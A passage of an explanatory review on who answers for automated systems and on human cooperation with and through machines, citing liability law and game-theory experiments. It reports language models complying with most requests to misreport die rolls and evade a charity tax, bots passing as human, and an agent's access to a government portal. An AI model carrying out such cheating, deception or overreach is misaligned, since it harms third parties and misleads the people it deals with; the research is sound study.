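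Danaher's conclusion therefore protects a careful manager from blame for a choice with no good answer, but not a manager who picked a bad system or called an ordinary budget cut tragic to avoid criticism. He recognises that companies may use machines to hide their responsibility, and wants people to deliberate openly before they delegate. He suggests that social insurance funds could compensate victims of unexpected harms without making any individual liable.

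### How people divide the blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, with one driving and the other able to intervene, and each could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

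Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore put too little pressure on carmakers to fix faulty automation, and suggest that regulators set safety standards instead. The finding fits Elish's argument that blame moves towards the human operator, but it does not show how real juries behave, since jurors hear evidence for days and can blame the manufacturer as well as the car.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), by contrast, found that participants blamed an automated car more than a human driver overall. The study compared mistakes made in easy and hard conditions, and participants blamed both the car and the human less when conditions were hard. The two studies are compatible because the automated car in this one drove alone, without the human driver who could share the blame under shared control.

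### What the law requires now

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, developers must design a high-risk system so that overseers can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, reject its output and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements resemble the tracing condition. But Article 14 does not settle who is liable when oversight fails, and because overseers often miss errors, companies may use them as crumple zones to absorb the blame.

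These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Compensation comes under separate rules. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability just because its lift learned something new. However, the directive covers harms such as injury and property damage, so it would not compensate the executive for her missed meeting.

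The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility for self-driving cars in advance. A company must answer for how an authorised car drives itself. Unlike the officer in Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, the company can change the machine's design. The person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. She must still take over if the car gives a proper warning, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

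Driver assistance is different because the person is still legally driving. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot was reaching for his dropped phone when the car hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman and seriously injuring her companion. In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In 2023 a California jury found no manufacturing defect in Autopilot in a case about another fatal crash. So a driver's duty to pay attention does not automatically protect the manufacturer, but the outcome depends heavily on the facts and the jury.

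A developer can also answer for an agent by explaining what it did, as OpenAI did in 2026 with its admissions about its agent's access to an Australian government portal. Such an admission helps close the accountability gap because the developer acknowledges that it must explain the agent's conduct. The admission does not settle whether anybody was at fault or who should pay for any harm.

### How liability affects care

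Liability also changes what people do before an accident. In a made-up example, a carmaker can add a sensor for $100 per car. The sensor cuts the number of cars that cause a crash from three in 10,000 to one, and each crash costs the victims $1 million. This lowers the expected harm from $300 to $100 per car, so society gains $200 for every $100 spent.

A carmaker that must pay for all the harm saves money by fitting the sensor. But if courts make it pay only a third and charge the rest to drivers, the sensor saves it about $67 per car, which is less than the sensor costs, so it does better by leaving the sensor out. Well-informed buyers might pay extra for a car that exposed them to fewer claims, but most buyers cannot judge this. Punitive damages increase the carmaker's incentive to fit the sensor. In *Benavides*, they raised Tesla's bill to well above the victims' total compensation of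 $129 million.

Holding the manufacturer liable for all harm can also weaken the driver's reason to watch the road, although she still risks her own safety. This matters for driver assistance, where both have to take care, but much less once the car drives itself and nobody expects her to watch. Liability does most good when it falls on people who can prevent the harm. For example, the Three Mile Island operators had no water gauge, and fining the managers might have led them to install one, but fining the operators would not have.

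Danaher's insurance fund could weaken the incentive too. Suppose ten carmakers of equal size pay the same amount per car into a fund that compensates all victims. If one of them fits the sensor, it bears the whole $100 cost, but its payments fall by only $20 per car, because the other nine share the saving. The fund could restore the incentive by charging each carmaker for the harm its own cars cause. Victims would still receive their money without having to prove anyone was to blame.

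## Do people cooperate with machines as they do with each other?

Liability gives carmakers a reason to take care, but courts don't deal with drivers who cut in front of a robotaxi because they know it will brake. Much everyday cooperation depends on people voluntarily passing up small advantages over each other. If people don't show machines the same restraint, groups of people and machines will gain less from working together than they could.

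In many experiments, people cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine, a difference researchers call the machine penalty. The penalty does not appear in some newer experiments, for reasons that are only partly clear.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma for two players. Each decides whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, use these points:

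| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 30 each | You get 0, partner gets 37 |
| **You defect** | You get 37, partner gets 0 | 17 each |

In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting, getting 37 points instead of 30 if the other player cooperates and 17 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But two players who cooperate earn 60 points in total, while two who defect earn only 34.

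Repeating the game lets players retaliate. Suppose that after every round there is an 80 per cent chance of another, so that a game lasts five rounds on average. The partner plays "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for good. Cooperating throughout earns 5 × 30 = 150 points on average. Defecting throughout earns 37 points once and then 17 in each of four more rounds, or 105. More generally, cooperating with such a partner pays if

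chance of another round ≥ (37 − 30) ÷ (37 − 17) = 0.35

Mutual defection is stable too, because a player who starts cooperating alone gets nothing. The repeated game is therefore partly a coordination problem, like the four-way stop.

### A program that cooperates and talks

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, wanted a program that could learn to cooperate with strangers, human or not, within a few rounds. They compared 25 algorithms across a catalogue of 144 two-player games. The best all-rounder was S++, which works as follows:

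1. From the description of the game, it computes a set of complete strategies, called experts. Some aim for fair cooperation, while others try to bully the partner.
2. It estimates the most that each expert could earn and sets aside those that fall short of its aspiration level, the average payoff it treats as achievable.
3. It picks one of the remaining experts and follows it for several rounds.
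4. It moves its aspiration level towards what it has just earned, then returns to step 2.

The update in step 4 is a weighted average:

new aspiration = *w* × old aspiration + (1 − *w*) × average payoff in the latest rounds

If *w* is 0.9, a program with an aspiration level of 30 points that earns 20 will lower that level to 29. It therefore keeps trying to establish cooperation for some time before it accepts a lower payoff.

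S++ cooperated with people about as often as people cooperated with each other, but both rates were low. Crandall and colleagues suspected that it needed "cheap talk", meaning non-binding messages that are free to send. They built a version called S# that sends proposals, threats and other phrases from a fixed list, chosen to match the expert it is following. It also favours experts that fit the partner's latest proposal. Communication was fairly easy to add because each expert is a strategy that can be described in words, whereas the inner workings of most learning programs are much harder to describe.

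In the last of three studies by Crandall and colleagues, 66 volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma and two other games against each other or against S#, on a screen that hid the partner's identity. Without messages, neither human pairs nor mixed pairs cooperated often. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both. Pairs of S# programs did substantially better than pairs of people, because many people broke off established cooperation, nearly always to their own disadvantage, and a sizeable share broke their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well as the machines if everyone had maintained cooperation and kept their promises.

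They also tried a game in which two players take turns picking from a set of nine blocks. An even split gives each player 18 points. If they alternate who gets the better blocks, one gets 40 and the other 10 in each round, so each averages 25. This is more efficient, but the player who accepts 10 has to trust the other to return the favour. An early version of S# used messages to establish this kind of cooperation with people, although it could not yet respond to their messages.

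S# made more threats and hostile remarks than people did, and people gave more praise, so friendliness does not explain its success. Many participants thought it was a person, so the study could not show whether they would have cooperated as much if they had known it was a program.

### When people know that the partner is a bot

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, tested this by independently varying the partner and what people were told about it. They had 698 online participants play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or S++, the version without messages. About half of each group received true information about their partner, and the rest received false information.

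Participants cooperated in 46 per cent of their decisions with bots and 41 per cent with people. Cooperation between people declined as the game went on, whereas S++ kept it steady by rewarding cooperation, forgiving occasional lapses and punishing long spells of defection. But participants cooperated less when they believed they were playing a bot, whether or not they were. Disclosure reduced cooperation with the bot by about 10 percentage points, enough to eliminate its advantage. Cooperation with the disclosed bot eventually matched cooperation between people, but only because cooperation between people had fallen by then.

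The label made no significant difference to cooperation in the first round. In the second and third rounds, people were significantly less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot, whether or not it had cooperated with them before.

Their reluctance also affected the program. S++ began with an aspiration level equal to the payoff from mutual cooperation. It lowered that level as people defected, and lowered it further when participants knew it was a bot. A lower aspiration level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation, so a machine that learns from its partners can become less cooperative when they defect.

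Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human, but this made essentially no difference.

### Efficiency against honesty

If these results hold more widely, a company can get more cooperation for its bot by letting people think it is human. Google had already demonstrated Duplex, a voice assistant that books restaurant tables by phone and says "um" like a person, and critics called it deceitful. The deception might also benefit the people deceived, because participants who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58).

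Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues think the people who deal with bots should decide whether bots may pass as human. But a bot can't ask each person for permission, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. People would have to agree beforehand to a policy that lets machines deceive them in certain situations. As a precedent, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues mention orchestras that have musicians audition behind a screen, which helps the jury choose better players by hiding information that might prejudice it.

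The comparison with blind auditions supports withholding information more than deception. The jury knows it can't see the player, whereas a machine that says "um" encourages listeners to believe it is human. Blind auditions also protect musicians from unfair treatment. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues accept that machines need no such protection, so efficiency alone has to justify the disguise.

Hidden bots could also harm people who have nothing to do with them. In the experiment, 180 participants played with another person but believed their partner was a bot, so the penalty fell on a human. If disguised bots became common, callers might start to suspect every voice on the phone. The experiment can't measure this harm, because all participants were told, truthfully or not, whether their partner was a person or a bot. The 10 points are better understood as what one bot gains by hiding while people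 still generally believe what they are told.

### Taking advantage of a machine

Good evidence suggests that people cooperate less with machines because they trust them to cooperate and see a chance to exploit them, rather than because they distrust them. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Deroy and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments using four classic social dilemmas and a new game of reciprocity. Participants expected AI partners to be as cooperative as human ones, but they cooperated less with the AI partners and felt less guilty about exploiting them.

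In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) recorded both what participants in a Spanish laboratory did and what they expected their partners to do. The researchers could therefore directly identify exploitation, meaning defecting while expecting the partner to cooperate. When the game lasted a single round, people were as likely to cooperate with an artificial agent as with a person. When it lasted a known number of rounds, they were less likely to cooperate with the agent and more likely to exploit it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues similarly found that the label began to matter only after the first round.

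Whether exploiting a machine makes society worse off depends on who gets the machine's earnings. Suppose a person and a machine play one round with the points in the table above. If both cooperate, each gets 30. If the person exploits the machine, she gets 37 and it gets nothing. When the machine's points benefit nobody, exploitation leaves people as a whole 7 points better off. When the points go to a principal, the person gains 7 but the principal loses 30, so people as a whole are 23 points worse off.

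In Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues' experiment, people exploited an artificial agent more than they exploited human partners, even though the agent acted on behalf of a human. So they can't have done this only because they didn't care about a machine's imaginary income. They may have overlooked the person the agent represented because they never met that person, much as a driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi may not think about its passenger.

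People also benefit from exploiting a machine only if it keeps cooperating, and in a long game they lose out if it stops. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of learning algorithm as opponents for people in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, one that mimicked people and one that maximised profit. People's cooperation depended on the opponent's type and strategy. A theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted their behaviour better when they faced the profit-maximising algorithm, which suggests that people think more strategically when their opponent is plainly strategic.

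Attitudes to exploiting machines also differ between countries. Participants in the United States cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with people, and felt bad only about exploiting people. Participants in Japan cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either. This is evidence that the machine penalty is not a fixed part of human nature.

### Playing with a chatbot

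The bots in the earlier experiments could send fixed phrases at most. Anwar and Georgalos let people converse freely with GPT-5.2, a model OpenAI has since superseded. They had 234 students at two British universities each play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Those who faced the chatbot knew it was an AI. Some could not talk to it, some chatted with it once before each game, and others chatted before every round. A fourth group chatted before every round with another person.

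| Partner | When they could chat | Rounds in which the participant cooperated | Rounds in which both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Never | 49% | 45% |
| Chatbot | Before each game | 84% | 81% |
| Chatbot | Before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Person | Before every round | About 77% | 69% |

One conversation before the game provided almost all of the benefit. The chatbot nearly always cooperated in the first round, with or without a conversation, so the change was in how people played. Without chat, an estimated 40 per cent of participants defected throughout, but this strategy almost disappeared when they could talk.

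Those defectors did not exploit the chatbot very successfully. Its play most resembled tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects earns 105 points on average, while one who always cooperates earns 150. Many participants therefore lost money because they didn't realise, or didn't believe, that the chatbot would cooperate if they did.

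With a human partner, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, at 40 per cent. With the chatbot, 40 per cent of people appeared to cooperate unconditionally, compared with 15 per cent with a human partner. These estimates are uncertain because someone who would retaliate against a defection looks the same as an unconditional cooperator if their partner never defects. People kept nearly all their promises to cooperate, but carried out their threats only about half the time when a partner defected.

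In this setting, disclosing that a partner was a machine does not seem to have reduced cooperation. But Anwar and Georgalos did not have people play each other without chat, so they can't tell whether conversation removed a machine penalty or whether there was none to remove. The participants who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, while those with a human partner and those without chat were in Birmingham. In the groups with repeated chat, people also had 120 seconds for each conversation with the chatbot, to allow for its slower replies, but only 40 seconds with a human partner. These differences seem unlikely to explain a jump from 49 to 84 per cent, but they could matter for the gap of about 8 points between chatbot and human partners. That gap was only marginally significant overall and was no longer clear in the last three games.

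A machine can also be too accommodating. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) gave language-model agents selfish, cooperative or fair personas and tested them with 1,152 participants. Only the fair agents won as much cooperation as people get from each other, even though they sometimes broke promises made before the game. Anwar and Georgalos's chatbot did not forgive endlessly either. It rarely defected first, but after a partner defected it punished for longer than people did. A partner that cooperates willingly but resists exploitation may do better than one that is only kind.

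### Three people and one bot

In larger groups, it may matter less whether a player is labelled a person or an AI. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had three people and a bot play ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player received 100 tokens per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.5. Some participants believed the fourth player was a person, and others believed it was an AI. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. After each round, participants saw the group's total but not who had given what.

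Among the 236 participants in the final sample, contributions depended mainly on what the group and the participant had given in the previous round. The AI label made no significant difference. Because this does not prove that the label had no effect, Mutzner and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which they had not planned in advance. It ruled out an effect of more than 5 tokens in either direction. The label also made no detectable difference in a single prisoner's dilemma played afterwards. Excluding the 44 participants who had doubted the description of their group did not change the main findings.

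Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the label didn't matter because participants saw only pooled results. A participant who sees a low total can't tell whether the AI or one of the people contributed too little, so the label gives her little to act on. This explanation is plausible but untested, because all of their groups received pooled results. A proper test would show some groups the individual contributions and see whether the label then mattered.

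Another reason for caution is that the bot's behaviour made little or no difference in the experiment, even though a bot that gave everything added 100 tokens a round and one that gave nothing added none. If participants hardly responded to the fourth player's behaviour, it is not surprising that they didn't respond to its label.

### What could explain the difference?

Group size alone doesn't seem to explain the penalty. The penalty appeared in several experiments with pairs but not in groups of four, yet Anwar and Georgalos also studied pairs, and their participants cooperated with the chatbot at least as much as with a person. Cooperation can also fall in groups, because people contribute less to a public good if they know that others in the group may be consulting AI.

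Who benefits from cooperation may matter more than the number of players. When someone cooperates with a single bot, no other person gains unless the bot acts on someone's behalf. In Mutzner and colleagues' game, three people played with one bot. Each token contributed became 1.5 tokens, which gave each player 0.375 and the three people 1.125 in total. Even a participant who cared nothing about the bot could therefore help the other two people by contributing, and she could not punish the bot by withholding tokens without hurting them too.

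This would explain why a label that matters in a pair might not matter in a mixed group, but not why people exploited an agent acting for somebody else or cooperated with a chatbot that had no use for its points. Anwar and Georgalos also cite research by von Schenk and colleagues in which people treated machines differently from humans even when the payoffs were identical. An experiment could isolate the effect by keeping the machine and the game the same and varying only whether the machine's earnings go to a person, to a charity or back to the experimenter.

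The evidence that communication increases cooperation is stronger. In Crandall and colleagues' study, it doubled cooperation with a program whose identity was hidden. In Anwar and Georgalos's study, it greatly increased cooperation even though people knew their partner was a program. Anwar and Georgalos also mention a finding by Niszczota and colleagues that talking increased cooperation with language models in single-round games, where nobody can retaliate later. Talking may help because people learn what to expect from an unfamiliar partner. If so, it would help most when the machine does what it said it would, and could backfire when it doesn't.

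### Rewards, punishments and complaints

Players can also change each other's conduct by attaching a price to it. In a public goods game with nearly 2,000 people, letting players reward or punish one another increased cooperation with partners whom they assumed to be machines. The incentive is easy to calculate. With the rules that Mutzner and colleagues used, a player who keeps 100 tokens instead of contributing them gains 62.5. A fine of more than 62.5 tokens would make free-riding a losing choice, whether or not she cares about machines. (Their own experiment had no fines.)

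Punishment can change the behavior of some machines but not others. S++ responds to poor results by trying other strategies, so people can change what it does by refusing to cooperate with it. The bots in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment followed fixed rules, so punishment would not have changed their behavior. A fine would affect such a machine only through its principal, who might reprogram it after losing enough money.

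People seem willing to complain about machines. RAND's *When AI Gets It Wrong, Will It Be Held Accountable?* describes a survey of 5,000 people who read about a qualified applicant turned down for a job, or an unemployed worker denied benefits and flagged for possible fraud. Some read that a person had made the decision, others that a computer had. Those who read about the computer were much more likely to call the process unfair and inaccurate, and about 10 percentage points more likely to say it was not transparent enough. Respondents were also quite prepared to challenge the computer's decision in court.

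But a lawsuit takes more time and money than answering a survey, so some people who say they would sue may not. In Anwar and Georgalos's games, participants who threatened to punish a partner often failed to follow through.

### When others may be using AI

A machine can affect cooperation even when it is not one of the players. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, studied people who could not use AI themselves but knew that other members of their group might consult it. These people contributed less to a public good than people in groups without AI. They also made less effort in a weakest-link game, a coordination problem in which the lowest effort in the group determines how well everyone does. Similarly, a flood wall protects a village only as well as its lowest section, so extra work on one section is wasted if a neighbour neglects his.

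The share of people willing to match what others gave stayed about the same, but people expected others to give less, thought a smaller amount was appropriate, and felt more distant from those who might be using AI. Lower expectations alone can greatly reduce cooperation in both games. If four people would each contribute as much as they expect from the rest, and each now expects less, the total will fall even though none of them has become less willing to cooperate.

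This weakens the case for hidden bots, since a policy of letting machines pass as human would leave people permanently unsure about their partners. But uncertainty does not always reduce cooperation. In research described in Petrova (2026), *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, people trusted and cooperated less when they knew that an AI was making decisions for a person, but behaved normally when they were unsure. The two results may differ because consulting an AI differs from letting it decide, or because participants thought AI use was more likely in one experiment than in the other.

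If low expectations are the main problem, groups could try showing members what the others contribute. People who expected little from colleagues with AI could then find out they were wrong. But if those colleagues did contribute less, the information would make matters worse.

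## What happens when people act through machines?

People may trust a player less when they know an AI decides for her, and she may also behave differently when a machine acts in her place. Walmart already uses AI agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, and they close deals in days instead of weeks or months, according to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. Someone at Walmart has to set the agents' goals beforehand, but need not be there when a supplier asks for a better price.

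This distance can improve people's conduct or make it worse. Someone who programs a machine in advance chooses a general rule before any temptation arises and may be unable to back out later, so the machine can serve as what economists call a commitment device, an arrangement that ties a person to a plan. But someone who gives a machine a vague instruction can also profit from its misconduct without having ordered any. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) mentions rent-setting software that was marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and engaged in unlawful price fixing. A landlord who would never call competitors to agree on rents might still buy such software.

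### Deciding before the temptation arises

In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) found that people act more cooperatively when they program a self-driving car than when they drive themselves. Participants chose whether to turn on the air conditioning after the car had stopped, which is comfortable for the passenger but bad for the environment. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans each played a four-person prisoner's dilemma ten times without communicating. Half decided at each stop, and the other half programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed the car were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off, however selfish or selfless they considered themselves. The whole study had 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute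 for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

The researchers had expected people to be more selfish when acting through machines. In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch says that earlier work on human intermediaries had suggested AI representatives might have this effect. He and his colleagues instead found that people were less selfish. They think this is because programming makes the immediate selfish reward less noticeable. A driver in a hot car thinks about the heat, while someone choosing settings before the trip has more reason to think about what would happen if every car ran its air conditioning.

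In one of the follow-up experiments, people still cooperated more when programming the car even though they could change their minds at any time, so the effect does not seem to depend on being locked in. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) had already reported four studies in which people acted more fairly through an agent. Some of these used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. In one study by de Melo, people behaved just as fairly when they stated beforehand what they would do in every possible situation, with no mention of programming. Deciding in advance may therefore account for most of the effect, and writing decisions down might work nearly as well as programming a machine.

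The air-conditioning game was a computer simulation, so participants didn't feel the heat. Immediate comfort is probably more tempting in a real car, which could make advance programming more useful, but the experiments can't show this. De Melo and colleagues found that personal experience influences how people program their machines. A commuter might therefore start with generous settings and make them less generous after a few weeks among selfish drivers, although in one experiment the effect did not depend on whether the other players cooperated or competed.

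### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Committing in advance matters more when a group has to build up contributions over many rounds, because a player who feels cheated halfway through may stop paying. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), using a public goods game in which the group tries to avoid a loss, as countries do when they pay to limit climate change.

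Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90 per cent chance that they all lose it. Each player keeps 20 for certain if everyone pays a fair share of 20, but has only a 10 per cent chance of keeping 40, or 4 on average, if nobody pays. The group is therefore better off when everyone pays, though each player would do better still if the others covered his share.

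Some participants played for themselves. Others picked one of five ready-made programs to play for them or configured their own. In a final version, three people played with three programs taken from successful groups.

| Who played | Number of groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 66.7% |
| Ready-made programs | 15 | 87% |
| Programs configured by participants | 8 | 87.5% |
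| Three people and three programs | 16 | 68.8% |

A preprint of *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* describes the five ready-made programs. Three always paid a fixed amount of 0, 2 or 4. A "compensator" paid only if the other five players had together paid 10 or less in the previous round, and a "reciprocal" program paid only if they had paid 10 or more. Participants saw the programs labelled only with letters such as A and B, so the names could not make one choice look kinder than another.

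Participants who configured their own program chose its first payment, a threshold, and what to pay when the others' contributions were above, at or below that threshold. About 41 per cent of these programs compensated, paying more when others paid less, and only 10.4 per cent reciprocated, paying more when others paid more. Compensating can rescue a group that is falling behind, but it also lets free-riders get away with paying less. Fernández Domingos and colleagues think delegation helps by removing the temptation to abandon a generous plan and the chance to react angrily to others.

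The evidence for this is thin. The percentages represent success in 8 of 12 groups of people, 13 of 15 groups with ready-made programs and 7 of 8 with configured ones, and chance could easily produce differences of that size. The groups of people also came from an earlier experiment. Mixing people with programs hardly changed the success rate, and participants in the mixed groups wrongly expected the programs to contribute less than people.

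### Good intentions and poor aim

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 460 people in 115 groups of four. Each player had 40 tokens, the group target was 80, and a group that missed it had a 50 per cent chance of losing everything it had left. In some groups people played for themselves, and in the others they programmed an agent to play for them. Half the versions offered three payments per round (0, 2 or 4) and half offered five (0, 1, 2, 3 or 4).

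Participants programmed an agent by specifying how much it should pay in each round, based on the average amount the other members had paid in the previous round. They could also write a second set of responses and choose how full the common account had to be before the agent switched to it. They could not change the program during the game. Afterwards, the researchers unexpectedly asked everyone to play again with the same group, and those who had used agents could reprogram them.

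The lower risk changes the arithmetic. A group of four starts with 160 tokens, so these are its prospects:

| Total the group pays in | Tokens left | Chance of keeping them | Average tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 50% | 80 |
| 78 | 82 | 50% | 41 |
| 80 | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| 92 | 68 | 100% | 68 |

Contributing nothing is as good on average as hitting the target exactly, so a group willing to gamble has no need to contribute. Just missing the target is by far the worst of these outcomes, because the group has contributed almost the full amount and still faces the risk. Overshooting is safer but wastes tokens.

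With three possible payments, delegating groups paid in significantly more than groups that played for themselves. Their average in the first game was about 92, well above the target, but they did not succeed significantly more often. With five possible payments, the two kinds of group paid in similar amounts, but groups playing for themselves reached the target 91 per cent of the time in both games, while only about half of the delegating groups did. Across both versions, 42 of 71 delegating groups succeeded in the first game, compared with 37 of 44 groups playing for themselves.

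Delegating groups failed because their totals varied widely. If totals fall evenly on both sides of the target, about half the groups miss it even though the average meets it. People playing for themselves can correct a shortfall as they go. Suppose three players pay 2 tokens a round and the fourth pays 1. After eight rounds the account holds 56 and is on course to end at 70, but the players can still reach the target of 80 by paying 3 each in the last two rounds. Agents can do this only if their owners have anticipated the problem, and these agents had only one switch for responding to the account.

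The agents also produced more inequality within groups. Most people who played for themselves either paid a steady fair share or paid a lot early and less later, which evens out over the game. Groups that delegated had more players who paid well above the fair share throughout, and few who started high and then paid less. Only 16 of the 284 people with agents had programmed payments that never changed, but an agent that responds to the group's average will keep paying the same amount if that average stays the same. One agent can therefore overpay round after round to make up for another that underpays, and its owner can't step in.

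Even so, people with agents whose group had missed the target in the first game raised their payments much more in the second game than those whose group had succeeded. Without agents, groups that had failed went on to pay less than groups that had succeeded, though only seven groups without agents had failed. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people may see an agent's low payments as a programming mistake rather than a betrayal, or may be calmer when they decide in advance. In the version with three payments, the delegating groups' average also fell from 92 to just under 80, so they learned roughly how much to pay, but not precisely enough to hit the target reliably.

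Differences between the two collective-risk experiments could explain their results. The smaller one used groups of six instead of four and a risk of 90 per cent instead of 50, which may have made coordination harder and betrayal more upsetting for people playing in person. Terrucha and colleagues' larger sample deserves more weight, but the main problem in their experiment may come from the interface. An agent that could read the account, count the remaining rounds and calculate the shortfall would probably be more precise than a person.

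### Cheating without giving the order

Older experiments on delegation between people are less encouraging. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe one by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants could choose an agent to decide how much of their money to give away. Participants tended to choose the agents who gave the least. In another, by Bartling and Fischbacher, people delegated more often when others could punish them for an unfair choice, because the punishment shifted to the agent.

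Köbis and colleagues used a common test of honesty to study whether acting through a machine gives people similar cover for dishonesty. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three ways of instructing a machine to report them.

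| How participants reported | What they had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Enter each result | About 95% |
| Through explicit rules | State which number the machine should report for each roll | About 75% |
| Through training examples | Pick one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Through a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

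In a second study with 801 people, participants who could use a machine could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half delegated, regardless of the kind of instruction the machine took, and they were about as honest as those who delegated in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that most people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has explicitly told the machine to lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she only stated a preference and that the machine worked out the rest.

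The figure of 15 per cent honesty for the dial may make the participants look worse than they were. The dial had seven settings and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so a participant who set it at random would be counted as honest one time in seven, or 14 per cent. Some participants may also have thought that a setting near the middle was a reasonable balance and not a small fraud. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported die rolls instead of these categories, and when they relabelled the two ends of the dial. The large difference between the dial and explicit rules therefore seems real.

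Honesty dropped by 20 points when participants gave the machine explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. These participants had to spell out every lie and still cheated more than those who reported in person, so discomfort about lying does not obviously explain the drop by itself. Perhaps telling a machine to lie, even in plain terms, feels less bad than lying oneself. Writing one rule also takes a single decision, while a person entering ten results has to decide to lie each time.

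### Orders that people refuse and machines follow

Language models let people instruct a machine in the same words they would use with an employee. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die-roll task, both for a human agent and for a machine agent. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate with explicit rules. The researchers found no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked human agents.

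Human agents refused to cheat far more often than machine agents did. The researchers paid 975 people to act as agents and gave them a financial incentive to follow their instructions. When the principal wanted them to cheat on every roll, about half refused. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. The difference remained when human agents received the instructions meant for machines and vice versa.

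The second task was closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, on which they owed a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, principals wanted machine agents to declare 82.9 per cent of income and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent. The language models complied with about 60 per cent of requests to declare nothing, compared with about 95 per cent of requests to cheat fully on the die rolls. Human agents complied with only 25 to 40 per cent of such requests across the two tasks. At these rates, replacing human agents with machines would more than double full cheating on the die rolls, even if principals gave the same orders.

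Köbis and colleagues then tried to make the models refuse by adding one of three messages. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, the second was a statement that inaccurate reporting of a die roll is dishonest, and the third was an outright ban: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They placed each message either in the system instructions, which a developer writes for all users, or at the end of the principal's request.

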